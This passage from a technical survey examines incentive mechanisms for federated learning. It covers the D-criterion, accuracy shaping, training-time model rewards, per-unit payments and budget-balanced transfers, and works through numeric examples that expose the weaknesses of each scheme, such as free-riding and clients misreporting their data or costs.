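This matrix shows how precisely the data determine the model in every direction. Statisticians reduce it to a single number with one of several common optimality criteria. The D-criterion is $\log\det \mathbf{M}$, a measure of total information. The E-criterion depends only on the direction with the greatest uncertainty, the A-criterion sums the parameters' uncertainties, and the V-criterion averages the prediction error over the kinds of record.

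Each client applies the criterion to the part of the population it cares about and subtracts a cost c for each record it collects. All clients receive the full model. The paper proves that if all clients have the same cost, the D-criterion is the only common criterion under which their equilibrium always has the best mix of records.

Suppose each of two clients can collect only one kind of record and cares only about that kind. The second client's records carry half as strong a signal, so it needs four times as many to reach the same precision. Each record costs 0.01. Under the E-criterion, the first client stops at 10 records and the second at 20, with error variances of 0.1 and 0.2. Splitting the same 30 records into 6 and 24 would have lowered the worst variance from 0.2 to 0.167, with both clients at that level. The second client stops too early because it doesn't consider that the group's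 score depends only on its own error variance. Under the D-criterion, each client collects 100 records, and this equal split is optimal by that criterion.

The D-criterion works because a client's private gain from another record equals the gain in total information. Both are $x_i^\top \mathbf{M}^{-1} x_i$ for a record of kind i from the client's own population. Each client therefore stops adding records where a planner maximising $\log\det \mathbf{M}$ minus the total cost would stop.

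This planner counts the information once, however many clients benefit from it, so the mix of data is right but the amount can be far too small. If the model has d parameters and each record has cost c, the clients collect d/c records in total. With two parameters and a cost of 0.01, they collect 200 records whether there are two clients or a hundred. If a hundred clients all cared about the whole model, their joint optimum would be 20,000 records. The criterion does not correct the free-riding in Karimireddy and colleagues' model.

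The result also requires clients to have equal costs. If one client collects common records at 0.01 each and another collects rare ones at 0.04, they stop at 100 and 25 records, although equal numbers would be best under the D-criterion. A planner who counted the costs would accept the same split, so it is a problem mainly when the server's objective includes the model's quality but not the clients' costs.

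### What a diversity score leaves out

The theorem assumes that clients judge the model by the D-criterion. A server can't decide what a hospital cares about, but it could pay clients according to the D-criterion. Suppose the hospital with 100 hours could contribute common records to one part of the model and rare records to a separate part, and were paid in proportion to $\log\det \mathbf{M}$. It would spend 50 hours on each. The server would get about 125 units of value, more than the 100 it gets when it pays by count but less than the 150 it would get from rare records alone.

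The hospital would divide its time in the same way if a rare record were worth 60 instead of 6. Such differences don't affect any client's incentives under the D-criterion, because rescaling one direction only adds a constant to the logarithm. The paper presents this as an advantage, since the equilibrium doesn't change if a client applies the model to a rescaled version of its data. It is also a weakness for a server with a particular target population. Scans from an obsolete machine could earn a large payment because they are unlike anything else in the training data, even if no hospital will ever use that machine again.

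The V-criterion is closer to a server's usual objective, because it measures average prediction error and the server can choose which cases to average over. But it doesn't guarantee that self-interested clients will supply the best mix of data. A server may therefore have to choose between a criterion that gives clients the right incentives and one that measures the server's objective.

The paper also proposes a mechanism that sets a target for each kind of record. If client k falls short, the server trains that client's copy of the model on only a fraction of the data,

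$$\gamma_k = \exp\left(-\frac{c_k}{r_k}\sum_i (\text{target}_i - w_i)_+\right)$$

where $r_k$ is the number of independent directions the client cares about and the sum covers the kinds of record it can collect. The plus sign means that only shortfalls count, so extra common records can't make up for missing rare ones. Suppose a client's targets are 50 common and 25 rare records, its cost is 0.01, and $r_k$ is 2. If it supplies 75 common records and no rare ones, it has met the total but gets a model trained on 88% of the data.

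For a client that values the model by the D-criterion, the penalty for leaving out a record exactly cancels the saving. The client therefore has no reason to stop before it reaches its targets, and the paper proves that meeting them is the only equilibrium. The targets maximize the information produced while leaving every client at least as well off as it would be alone. To set and enforce them, the server needs each client's costs, the kinds of record it can collect, and the number of each it has contributed. The paper tests the mechanism only in a simulation with two clients and three kinds of record.

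### Recent models mostly leave out the choice of data

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study clients with different data, but few let a client choose which data to supply. In Procaccia and colleagues' model, a client draws samples at random from its own population, so it can't avoid an expensive record or seek out a useful one. Even so, they prove that finding the cheapest set of contributions that meets everyone's target is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. They also give an efficient approximation whose cost is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

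Alkarmi and colleagues' payoff uses fixed usefulness weights, so a hospital that replaced its rare records with the same number of common ones would receive the same payment. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* leaves measures that reflect the data's distribution for future work.

*DAVED* (2024) applies experimental design, the branch of statistics behind the D-criterion, to data markets. But choosing the most informative records is useful only if the records are genuine. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) points out that many existing methods value data as submitted, without verifying them or giving their owners a reason to be truthful. Under such a method, a client paid for diversity may find it cheaper to make common records look rare than to collect rare ones.

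## Giving better models to clients who contribute more

A server can penalize a client by giving it a less accurate copy of the model instead of fining it. Copying a model takes almost no resources, so the server can also give the best version to every client that earns it. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020) set out conditions for doing this fairly. For example, two clients whose data would always improve the model equally should get equally valuable models. Karimireddy and colleagues object that guarantees for this kind of reward assume clients are already willing to contribute the data they have. Their mechanism, accuracy shaping, aims to make clients collect more data than they would alone.

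### Accuracy that rises slightly faster than cost

Let $m_i^*$ be the amount of data client i would collect alone. If it contributes $m_i$ samples, the server gives it a model with accuracy

$$A_i = \begin{cases} a(m_i) & \text{if } m_i \le m_i^* \\ a(m_i^*) + (c_i + \varepsilon)(m_i - m_i^*) & \text{if } m_i^* \le m_i \le m_i^{max} \\ a\big(\sum_j m_j\big) & \text{if } m_i \ge m_i^{max} \end{cases}$$

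Up to its solo amount, the client gets a model only as accurate as its own data would produce. It would stop there if it worked alone, so the server rewards each further sample with an accuracy gain slightly larger than the sample's cost, with ε as the margin. These gains end at $m_i^{max}$, where the client's accuracy reaches that of the model trained on everybody's data, the best the server can offer.

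In the easy problem with ten clients, each sample costs about 0.000001 and each client would collect 10,000 samples alone. If the other nine contribute 26,080 samples each, the tenth has these choices (ignoring ε):

| Samples contributed | Accuracy received | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.922 | 0.005 | 0.917 |
| 10,000 | 0.930 | 0.010 | 0.920 |
| 18,000 | 0.938 | 0.018 | 0.920 |
| 26,080 | 0.946 | 0.026 | 0.920 |
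| 40,000 | 0.946 | 0.040 | 0.906 |

The margin ε breaks the tie between the three middle rows in favour of 26,080 samples. All ten clients choose this amount, for a total of about 260,800 samples, compared with 10,000 when they share freely.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no mechanism can collect more data at equilibrium if it never promises more accuracy than the pooled data allow and never gives a client a worse model than the client's own data would produce. The second condition lets a client fall back on its solo amount, so to get more, the server has to raise the client's accuracy by at least enough to offset the cost of the extra samples. At 26,080 samples per client, the server is already giving clients all the accuracy the pooled data allow. A larger federation can offer slightly more accuracy, but even with unlimited clients the figure only rises to 30,000 each, three times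 the solo amount.

At this equilibrium every client receives the full model, so the server never has to degrade anybody's copy. The threat of a degraded copy is enough to make clients contribute, provided they believe it. A client that contributed only 10,000 samples would get a model with an accuracy of 0.930, although the server could give it one with 0.946 at no loss to itself. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the server always follows its published rule, even when it gains nothing from doing so.

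### Who benefits from the extra data

Accuracy shaping gives each client exactly the utility it would get by training alone, which is 0.92 in this example. The clients' joint utility is 9.20, lower than the 9.29 they get from free-riding and the 9.36 at their joint optimum. Compared with free-riding, they collect 250,800 more samples, which lowers their joint utility by 0.251, while the better model raises it by only 0.161.

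The outcome is still good for a server that cares only about error, because more data could remove only another 0.4 percentage points of error, compared with 2 under free-riding. Karimireddy and colleagues say the surplus goes to the model's end users, who get better accuracy. They also argue that collecting as much data as possible will probably be best for society in the long term, even if free access is better in the short term.

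This makes data volume a proxy for society's welfare, and whether it is a good one depends on how much end users value accuracy. In the ten-client example, accuracy shaping does better than free-riding only if a point of accuracy is worth at least 5.6 times as much to all end users together as to one client. It does better than the clients' joint optimum only if that ratio is at least 30. These ratios are plausible for self-driving cars, where a better model may save the lives of people who never bought such a car. They are less plausible for a group of hospitals that use the model only on their own patients and already count the patients' benefit in their utility.

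### When no client would start alone

In the hard problem, where training alone isn't worthwhile for any client, clients contribute no data under free sharing. With accuracy shaping, the same ten clients can together contribute about 202,000 samples and train a model with an accuracy of 0.81. But each client's data costs are also 0.81, so its utility is zero.

Contributing nothing is an equilibrium here too, because no client gains by starting alone. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark, although they state in their theorem that the mechanism has a unique equilibrium. They prove that each client has one best response to any given contributions by the others, but that doesn't rule out a second equilibrium. The easy problem has only one equilibrium, because each client would collect data even if the others did not.

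They consider the empty equilibrium unlikely in practice because it has lower utility. But they also show that accuracy shaping leaves clients with the utility they would have alone, which is zero in the hard problem. Clients therefore gain only the tiny margin ε in the equilibrium where they contribute data, so they have almost no reason to prefer it.

They also suggest that the platform commit to collecting some data itself. In this example it would need about 1,900 samples. With fewer, even the full model wouldn't benefit the first client enough to justify joining.

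### Costs that only the clients know

The flat stretch in the table, from 10,000 to 26,080 samples, makes the mechanism sensitive to errors in the server's cost estimate. If a sample costs each client 5% more than the server estimates, extra samples cost slightly more than they are worth to the client, so each client does best by contributing about 9,680, a fall of 63%. The server then has to carry out its threat against all ten clients. If the server overestimates the cost by 5% instead, each client contributes about 25,250 samples, a fall of only 3%, so a server that is unsure of the cost should choose a high estimate.

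Clients would also like the server to overestimate their costs. Karimireddy and colleagues defend the assumption that costs are known by citing driving a car and labelling an image, where outsiders can estimate the expense. Where outsiders can't, the server has to rely on the costs clients report, which gives clients another measure to game.

In a federation so large that the full model has an accuracy of practically 0.95, a client whose samples cost 0.000001 each has to contribute 30,000 to get that model, while a client with twice that cost has to contribute 18,900. If the low-cost client claims to have the higher cost, it gets the same model while contributing 11,100 fewer samples.

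To prevent this, the server can offer a choice between the full model for 30,000 samples and a model with an accuracy of 0.928 for 7,800 samples. A low-cost client then no longer gains by pretending to have high costs, and a high-cost client prefers the second option. But the high-cost client gets a model only slightly better than the one it could train alone, which would have an accuracy of 0.925. So when costs are private, some clients receive degraded models at equilibrium.

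The server could also offer everybody the full model for 18,900 samples. High-cost clients would break even, and low-cost clients would get a utility of 0.931 instead of 0.920. Economists call the extra 0.011 an information rent, because the clients earn it by knowing something that the server doesn't. If 30% of clients have low costs, this single offer collects more data than the two options, which would average 14,500 samples per client. If 70% do, the two options collect more, averaging 23,300. Under Karimireddy and colleagues' formula, the server would switch to two options once a third of the clients have low costs. In this example that is too early, since the single offer collects more until the share reaches a half.

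*Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu et al., 2024) extends the analysis to any number of cost levels. The server knows how many clients it has and how common each cost level is, but not which client has which cost. It maximizes expected accuracy instead of the amount of data, and these goals can conflict even when every sample is genuine. In the paper's example, two clients each have a 60% chance of being type 1 and a 40% chance of being type 2, and the server has to divide a quota of 5 units between the types. Asking type 1 for all 5 collects the most data on average, but 16% of the time both clients are type 2 and the server gets nothing. If accuracy grows with the square root of the data, the server should ask type 1 for about 4.2 units and type 2 for about 0.8.

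Wang and colleagues also prove that under the best contract, the clients with the lowest costs must get the best model and those with the highest costs gain nothing by joining. In their simulation of a federation where one type's costs are 500 times another's, the highest-cost client contributes 104.3 units of data at 0.5 per unit, for a total cost of 52.15, and receives a model worth 52.2. Its net gain is only 0.05, yet they present the result as a sign that small players can benefit alongside dominant ones. In another simulation, the contract asks the lowest-cost clients for less data than they would have collected alone, because asking for more would have led them to choose the option meant for the next type.

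### Samples that the server cannot see

Accuracy shaping rewards clients for the number of samples they contribute, which the server can easily count if clients send it their data, as in the original model. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that if the data had to stay private, the server would also need a way to stop clients submitting fake samples. *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) adapts the mechanism to data that stay with the clients. Its version, RealFM, also pays money for each sample beyond the solo amount and allows a client's benefit to rise non-linearly with accuracy.

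RealFM relies on each client to tell the server how many samples it is using, what a sample costs and how much it values accuracy. A client that exaggerates its sample count receives a better model and more money, so the proof that RealFM eliminates free-riding applies only to honest clients. In *FACT or Fiction*, Bornstein, Bedi and others later wrote that no earlier mechanism against free-riding had addressed truthfulness.

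In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, RealFM drew in up to about 10,000 times as much data as a version of Karimireddy and colleagues' mechanism. Much of the difference may come from different assumptions about how much clients value accuracy. Bornstein and colleagues suggest that a client's benefit from accuracy $a$ is $1/(1-a)^2 - 1$, which makes an improvement from 98% to 99% worth about 50,000 times as much as one from 48% to 49%. Under the older mechanism, the two improvements are worth the same. A client with RealFM's benefit function will collect more data even when it trains alone, and Bornstein and colleagues attribute part of the increase in data to that function.

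RealFM allows clients' data to differ but assumes that the shared model is better than any client could train alone. Bornstein and colleagues admit that this can fail for a client whose data are very unlike the majority's. Threatening to withhold the shared model then gives that client no reason to contribute. *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (2026) also shows that a newcomer can make the model worse for the clients already taking part. A rule that rewards clients for the number of samples they contribute would still reward that newcomer.

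### Withholding the model during training

Federated averaging makes it hard to withhold a good model from clients who contribute less. The server sends clients the current model in every round, so a client can keep its latest copy and ignore the degraded version it gets at the end. In *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, Wu, Amiri and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to accuracy shaping and propose limiting what clients receive from the start of training.

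In their algorithm, IAFL, every client keeps its own version of the model. After each round, the server gives it the average of its own update and a random selection of the other clients' updates. The share of the others' updates that client i receives is

$$\gamma_i = \left(\min\left\{\frac{p_i}{p_{ceil}},\,1\right\}\right)^{1-\kappa}$$

where $p_i$ is its measured contribution, $p_{ceil}$ is a ceiling that the server sets, and κ is between 0 and 1. With 50 clients and κ = 0, a client at a quarter of the ceiling gets 13 of the other 49 updates. With κ = 0.5 it gets 25. A higher κ gives low contributors better models but weakens their reason to contribute more.

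Wu and colleagues first considered comparing each client with the largest contributor instead of a fixed ceiling. They found that this can produce equilibria in which all clients contribute similarly little. Each client is then close to the largest contribution, so each gets nearly all the updates. The fixed ceiling avoids this, but a client that has reached it gains nothing by contributing more.

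When the models diverge, clients with poor models send back poor updates, which worsen the models of the clients that receive them, including the largest contributors. To limit this, the server sends a client a shared reference model with probability q in each round. In a test on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, raising q from 0 to 1% improved the clients' accuracy but weakened the link between contribution and reward. Wu and colleagues measure this link by the correlation between the accuracy of the model each client receives and the accuracy it could achieve alone. This correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.61.

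At 1%, a free-rider would receive the reference model about ten times in 1,000 rounds. Wu and colleagues note that the free-rider's model gets worse again as it goes back to training on few updates. But the free-rider could save the reference model and leave. *Aequa* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) also criticises these broadcasts for helping free-riders.

Tastan and colleagues instead use a "slimmable" neural network, which contains smaller working versions of itself. The clients train all the versions together, and after training the server gives the full network to the largest contributors and narrower ones to the rest. Every client handles the full model during training, so they assume that each client trains inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the device's owner can't read. A federation of ten banks could perhaps insist on this,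 but the requirement would exclude many ordinary devices. In a second version, the server sends low contributors only the narrower network during training.

### What earns a better model

IAFL works with any measure of contribution, which Wu and colleagues regard as an advantage. In one experiment, they measured contribution by the share of rounds each client joined. The correlation between participation and the accuracy of the model received was 0.94, and the clients' average accuracy was 44%, compared with 24% for the best of the other methods. Clients did not choose their participation rates, so the experiment shows that the reward followed the measure but not how clients would respond. A client that wanted the best model could join every round with ten samples, as it would if it were paid a fee for attendance.

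Tastan and colleagues use a client's standalone accuracy, the accuracy of a model trained only on that client's data, as one proxy for its contribution. A high standalone accuracy is harder to reach with only a few samples, but this measure undervalues clients with unusual data. If a client has only pictures of shirts, its model will score about 10% on a balanced test of ten kinds of clothing, even if no other client has any shirts.

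Their allocation rule tries to give every client roughly the same improvement over its standalone accuracy. Suppose three clients could reach 60%, 70% and 80% alone and the shared model reaches 90%. The server gives them models that are about 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. If the third client improves its data and reaches 85% alone while the shared model stays at 90%, it still gets a 90% model, but the other two clients' models drop to 65% and 75%. The best client therefore has no reason to improve unless doing so also improves the shared model.

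In *Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2022), Kong, Li and Zhou have the server rank the uploaded models by their performance on a validation set. Each client receives a combination of the models ranked no higher than its own, so the top client gets a combination of all the models and the bottom client gets back only its own. The server doesn't need to know the clients' costs, but it does need a good validation set, which Wu and colleagues consider unrealistic. Rankings also exaggerate small differences. If several clients have almost identical scores, a gain of a tenth of a point could move the lowest of them above all the others.

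Other schemes try to measure what each client adds to the group. The Shapley value, a standard tool from game theory, credits each client with the improvement it brings when it joins, averaged over every possible joining order. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) proposes counting proportional improvements instead. Raising a model's score from 10 to 20 then earns more than raising it from 80 to 92, although the second increase is larger in points. That would poorly suit a server that most wants the last few points of accuracy, which Bornstein and colleagues assume are the most valuable.

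*SI-ChainFL* (2026), a system for sharing data on high-speed railways, bases its Shapley scores on how much a client helps predict rare events and on the diversity, quality and timeliness of the client's data. The scores decide which clients' updates the server uses and which clients receive the updated model. This gives clients a direct reason to supply rare cases, if the designers have identified the right events in advance.

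*Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that rewards clients with combined predictions and money instead of a model. Clients pool the predictions of their separate models, and the scheme measures each client's contribution by the average weight of its model in the combination. If the weights vary from case to case, a model that is essential for one rare disease and useless for everything else will have a low average weight.

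## Paying clients for each unit of data

A client that has no use for the model doesn't benefit from a better copy of it, so a server that wants the client's data has to pay money. The amount of data the client contributes then depends on how the payment for one more unit compares with the cost of providing it, and a small difference between the two can change that amount by a very large margin.

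### A fixed pot shared in proportion to data

A server can cap its spending by announcing a fixed pot and dividing it in proportion to the data each client supplies. Cao, Gao and Huang (2025), in *A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, work out how much data this buys. Leaving aside fixed costs, a client that supplies $z_i$ units at a cost of $P_i$ each earns

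$$\frac{z_i}{Z}\,\tau - P_i z_i$$

where τ is the pot and Z is the total from all clients. One more unit increases the client's share but makes its existing units worth less. The client therefore stops when

$$\tau\,\frac{Z - z_i}{Z^2} = P_i$$

Adding up this equation for all M clients gives the equilibrium total:

$$Z = \frac{(M-1)\,\tau}{\sum_i P_i}$$

With five clients, a unit cost of 1 and a pot of 100, the clients supply 80 units in total. Each supplies 16 units, receives 20 and makes a profit of 4. Competition reduces the clients' profits, so the same pot would buy 50 units from two clients and 99 from a hundred.

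The total depends on the pot and the clients' costs, so the server gets 80 units whether training requires 20 or 500. Cao and colleagues let the server choose the pot to suit its needs. If the model is worth $A\ln(1+bZ)$ to the server, the best pot is $A - \sum_i P_i/(b(M-1))$, which comes to 100 in this example if A is 110 and b is 0.125. The server can calculate this only if it knows the clients' costs and how quickly the value of extra data falls. The calculation also treats all data as equally useful.

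A larger pot does not attract clients with expensive data. Suppose one of the five clients is a rural hospital whose data costs 2 per unit. The other four supply 75 units and receive 1.33 per unit, so the hospital stays out. If the server raises the pot to 1,000, the four supply 750 units and still receive 1.33 per unit, so the hospital still has no reason to join. Cao and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that every client's cost is low enough for it to take part.

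If the server can't verify the data, a client can inflate its claim without spending anything. A client that claims 16 units without collecting them keeps 20 instead of 4. Larger claims also stop honest clients from collecting data. If the other four expect one client to claim 100 units, they collect nothing, because the first unit any of them collected would earn less than it costs. The rewarded measure then rises from 80 to 100 while the real total falls to zero. The server still pays out exactly 100, so the problem doesn't show in its accounts.

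In Cao and colleagues' system, clients hire workers to collect the data. Each client divides its share of the payment pool among its workers by the same rule, which gives each worker the same reason to exaggerate.

### A reward that rises with everyone's effort

A shared pot makes the clients rivals. Liu, Wang and Zuazua (2024), in *Nonlinear Equilibrium Transitions in a Potential Game Model for Federated Learning*, study a reward under which each client's work raises the rate of pay for all of them. In each round, a client makes $s_i$ passes through its data and earns

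$$\lambda\, s_i\,\bar{s} - \alpha_i s_i^2$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average number of passes across clients and $\alpha_i$ sets the client's cost. The server controls only the reward factor, λ. The cost grows with the square of the effort because clients become less willing to do more, for example as a phone's battery runs down.

Liu and colleagues give an example with two clients that each make between one and five passes, with α = 1. If the other client makes $s_j$ passes, a client does best with

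$$s_i = \frac{\lambda}{4-2\lambda}\, s_j$$

or the nearest permitted number. When λ is below 4/3, each client wants to do less than the other, so both sink to one pass. Above 4/3, each wants to do more than the other, and both climb to five. At exactly 4/3, any equal number of passes is an equilibrium. Raising λ from 1.3 to 1.4 therefore multiplies the work by five. It also raises the server's bill from 2.6 to 70, because the rate of pay rises along with the effort. No setting reliably produces three passes.

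The same jump appeared in simulations with 1,000 clients whose limits ranged from 20 to 30 passes. Raising λ from 1.99 to 2.90 increased the average effort only from 1.00 to 1.32 passes. According to Liu and colleagues' formulas, the average jumps to more than 13 passes just above 2.90. When they trained models with these amounts of effort, accuracy improved most across the jump and very little after it. An operator who raised the reward gradually might conclude that clients don't respond to money, and then face a much larger bill after one more small increase.

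To predict the jump, the server needs to know the clients' costs. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring devices, studying past participation or running short surveys, but clients have a reason to overstate their costs in a survey if they expect doing so to raise their pay. The exact result holds only when costs grow with the square of effort.

A client can make 25 passes through the same ten samples, so the number of passes measures computation rather than data. The server receives only the finished update, so it has to rely on the client's report of how many passes it made. Unlike with a shared pot, an exaggerated claim here raises every client's rate of pay, so the other clients have no reason to object.

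### Paying exactly what the data cost

If clients make neither a profit nor a loss on each sample, they have no reason to want a higher or lower count. Procaccia and colleagues use this idea in their pay-what-you-contribute mechanism. The server decides how much each client supplies, which avoids the waste they find even in the best equilibrium among uncoordinated clients. Each client first reports how its data are distributed. The server calculates the amounts, the clients supply them, and client i receives

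$$p_i = c_i m_i + C_i$$

where $c_i$ is its cost per sample, $m_i$ is the amount the server asked for, and $C_i$ is a constant. A negative $C_i$ works as an entry fee.

Finding the cheapest amounts of data that meet every client's accuracy target is NP-hard, and so is just checking whether a given number of samples from one client is enough. Training eliminates a wrong model only if some sample exposes one of its errors. Finding a small set of samples that exposes every wrong model is a version of set cover, the NP-hard problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item.

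The server can find a good approximation with a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Suppose two candidate models disagree on a fraction $q_i$ of client i's data. The chance that no sample tells them apart is $\prod_i (1-q_i)^{m_i}$. Taking logarithms turns a limit on this chance into a linear condition on the amounts:

$$\sum_i m_i \log\frac{1}{1-q_i} \ge \log\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

Here |H| is the number of candidate models and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The program applies the condition to every pair of models whose disagreement would matter to some client, then finds the cheapest amounts that satisfy all the conditions. Clients report only the fractions, not the data.

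The cost is at most $1 + \log|H|/\log(1/\delta)$ times the minimum, or 2.3 times with 50 candidates and δ = 0.05. In a test on handwritten characters, the program's sample counts were 1.67 to 4.24 times the number needed. The ratio was 3.94 with 15 candidates, which fits the guarantee only if the clients accepted missing their targets about 40% of the time, unless rounding up to whole samples explains part of it. The server pays for the surplus, and the clients have no reason to point it out.

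### When truthful reporting is the best choice

Under the mechanism, a client's utility is

$$a_i - c_i m_i + c_i m_i + C_i = a_i + C_i$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the model meets the client's target and 0 otherwise. The most the client can get is $1 + C_i$. Procaccia and colleagues argue that a truthful client always gets this, because the server chooses amounts that meet its target, and that the mechanism is therefore strategyproof.

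However, the amounts meet a client's target only if the other clients have also described their data truthfully. In the earlier example, Alice's data are 98% item A and 2% item B, Bob's are the reverse, and each needs both items in the training data. If both report truthfully, the program requires two samples from each. But if Bob's report is false and his data are really like Alice's, the four samples include item B only 8% of the time, and Alice misses her target. If she copies Bob's false report, the server treats item A as rare everywhere and requires 217 samples, which will almost certainly include both items, so her lie raises her utility by 1.

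Telling the truth is therefore a client's best choice if the other clients are truthful, but not necessarily if they aren't. Doshi, Kesari and colleagues (2025) note in *Incentivize Contribution and Learn Parameters Too* that when one client's benefit depends on another's private information, it is impossible to guarantee that truth-telling is best regardless of what the others do.

The mechanism also depends on the server paying exactly the right rate. If it pays r per sample instead of the true cost c, a client that meets its target gets

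$$1 + (r-c)\,m + C$$

and has a reason to influence m. Suppose Bob is honest, there are no fees, and a sample costs Alice 0.002 but earns her 0.003. If the server considers her the cheaper supplier, the same lie gets her an order for 217 samples instead of two. Her real samples still meet both clients' targets, and her utility rises from 1.002 to 1.217. If the server pays her only 0.001 and considers Bob cheaper, the lie passes the whole order to Bob and raises her utility from 0.998 to 1.

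Procaccia and colleagues assume that the server knows each client's cost, for example from posted prices for labels, metered computing or annotation contracts. But a client can change its cost. If it labels its samples carelessly for half the cost, it profits on every sample paid at the original rate. It then has a reason to ask for more work and do it badly, unless payment also depends on quality.

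They also assume that the server can make clients supply the amounts it calculates, and suggest using cryptographic proofs and auditable records to do so. Without enforcement, a client that skips the work keeps the whole payment as profit and loses only if it needed the data to meet its own target.

### Could another payment rule do better?

A server cannot easily pay less and still get truthful reports. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism encourages truthful reports through a different payment rule, but it requires computing the exact cheapest amounts of data, which is hard. Procaccia and colleagues prove that when the amounts are approximate, the server must pay each client its cost plus a constant under a broad class of strategyproof rules.

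An approximation leaves some slack in how much data the server requests. One report may lead the server to ask a client for 500 samples and a slightly different report for 501, even though either amount would meet every target. The client prefers the report that leads to 501 if the payment rises by more than the cost of the extra sample, and the one that leads to 500 if it rises by less. The client has no reason to favor either report only if the rise equals the cost.

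The theorem covers two clients whose payments depend on their reports only through the amounts the server calculates. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the slack in their own program is necessary, but only for specially constructed problems in which each client supplies at least $2|H|\log|H|$ samples, about 390 for 50 candidate models. A better rule for ten hospitals may therefore exist.

Under pay-what-you-contribute, the server funds the payments, though it can recover some of the money through entry fees. Training alone, Alice would need 149 samples at a total cost of about 0.30, so she would accept a fee of 0.004, which is enough to cover her half of the four samples. But the server can't base a client's fee on that client's own report without giving the client another reason to lie, so the fees generally won't equal what the server pays out. Doshi and colleagues list the mechanism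 as budget-balanced, meaning that all payments sum to zero, but Procaccia and colleagues list its lack of budget balance among its drawbacks.

The money can also come from outside the federation. *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* uses payments from the model's customers, and reports a 93% reduction in extra incentive costs compared with existing mechanisms. The customers bear the cost instead of the clients and the server, but the server still needs some measure for dividing the money.

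### Clients that pay one another

Several mechanisms need no outside money because some clients pay others. In *Incentives in Federated Learning* (2023), Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues model clients that weigh the benefit of learning against the cost of sharing data. Yi and colleagues credit them with showing that an equilibrium exists and proposing budget-balanced payments that maximise welfare across the clients. Doshi and colleagues use transfers to make clients contribute all their data. Alkarmi and colleagues compare two ways of charging clients for what they receive, an externality mechanism and one based on Shapley values.

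| | Who pays | What the server relies on | Result at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murhekar and colleagues | Clients, among themselves | Reported amounts and costs | Greatest total welfare for the clients |
| Doshi and colleagues | Clients that contribute less than the others' average | Reported amounts and updates | Every client contributes all its data |
| Externality mechanism | Clients that benefit more than their own data cost | Clients' proposed amounts and prices | Greatest total utility for the clients |
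| Shapley mechanism | Clients that benefit more than their Shapley value | Contributions and each client's benefit | Each client's benefit plus payment equals its Shapley value |

All four assume that clients actually supply the amounts of data the server counts. Procaccia and colleagues say that Murhekar and colleagues' model also treats samples as interchangeable. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Murhekar and colleagues found that their incentives produced higher welfare than federated averaging or the same protocol without incentives. They measured welfare as a mean of the clients' utilities that can give extra weight to the worst-off.

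Doshi and colleagues' transfer rule shows how such payments can work. Client i receives

$$p_i = t\Big(s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s_j\Big)$$

where $s_i$ is its sample count, n is the number of clients and t is the rate. Clients that contribute more than the average of the others receive money, those that contribute less pay, and the payments always sum to zero.

In the easy problem from Karimireddy and colleagues' model, ten clients with a cost of 0.000001 per sample collect 10,000 samples in total when they share freely, but 46,400 would be best for them jointly. They collect 46,400 if the payment per sample, t, is nine-tenths of the cost. How they divide the work doesn't affect their utility. If one client collects everything, the others pay it about 0.042 in total, and all ten have a utility of 0.936, the same as if they had split the work equally.

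The rate t has to be accurate, though. When t is 99% of the cost, the total contribution rises to about 215,000 samples. Once t equals the cost, each client contributes all its data, however little the extra data improve the model.

### Making every client contribute everything

Doshi and colleagues deliberately set t high enough to have that effect. In the first phase of their algorithm, the clients raise their reported amounts until each reaches its maximum, while the model stays unchanged. In the second, they train the model on all their data. If the clients' combined loss is smooth and strongly convex, the algorithm converges to the best model for the full dataset.

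Their measure of social welfare counts the value of the model to the clients but not the cost of the data, so it favours larger contributions almost by definition. Suppose the ten clients in the easy problem have 100,000 samples each. Contributing all of them would raise accuracy to 0.948 but reduce each client's utility to 0.848, compared with 0.920 for training alone. Because the clients contribute equally, they receive no payments to offset this loss. The theorem assumes that they participate, but in practice they would want to leave.

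A client with little data can lose while others gain, even if it contributes everything it has. If three hospitals contribute all of their 100, 200 and 600 records, the first pays 300t, the second pays 150t and the third receives 450t. The smallest hospital could reduce its bill by claiming more records, and since t is higher than the cost of a sample, a false claim is more profitable than a real contribution. A server that knows the size of each dataset can limit such claims, but a client can still announce its full dataset and then train on a tenth of it.

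Doshi and colleagues recognise that clients may misreport. In one of their examples, a client gains by reporting 240 samples and sending an all-zero update. Another version of their mechanism pays each client more when the other clients value the model more highly, and penalises clients for misstating their own valuations. They present a proof that, under this version, reporting truthfully is a client's best choice in each round if the others do the same.

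To apply the penalty, the server must know how much the model is worth to each client, which depends on private data. The proof also assumes that every lie triggers the penalty, but under the published formula, a client that sends a false update and correctly states the value of the resulting model pays no penalty. This gap may do little harm, because once a client has finished training, such a lie is profitable only if it raises the clients' combined valuation.

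With these additional payments, the budget no longer balances. Doshi and colleagues cite the economists Green and Laffont's result that no mechanism can combine budget balance, truthfulness and an optimal outcome. As an alternative, they suggest discarding the highest and lowest values of each parameter's update before averaging. This kept welfare nearly unchanged in tests where up to 20% of clients were adversarial, but it could discard honest updates from a client with unusual data.

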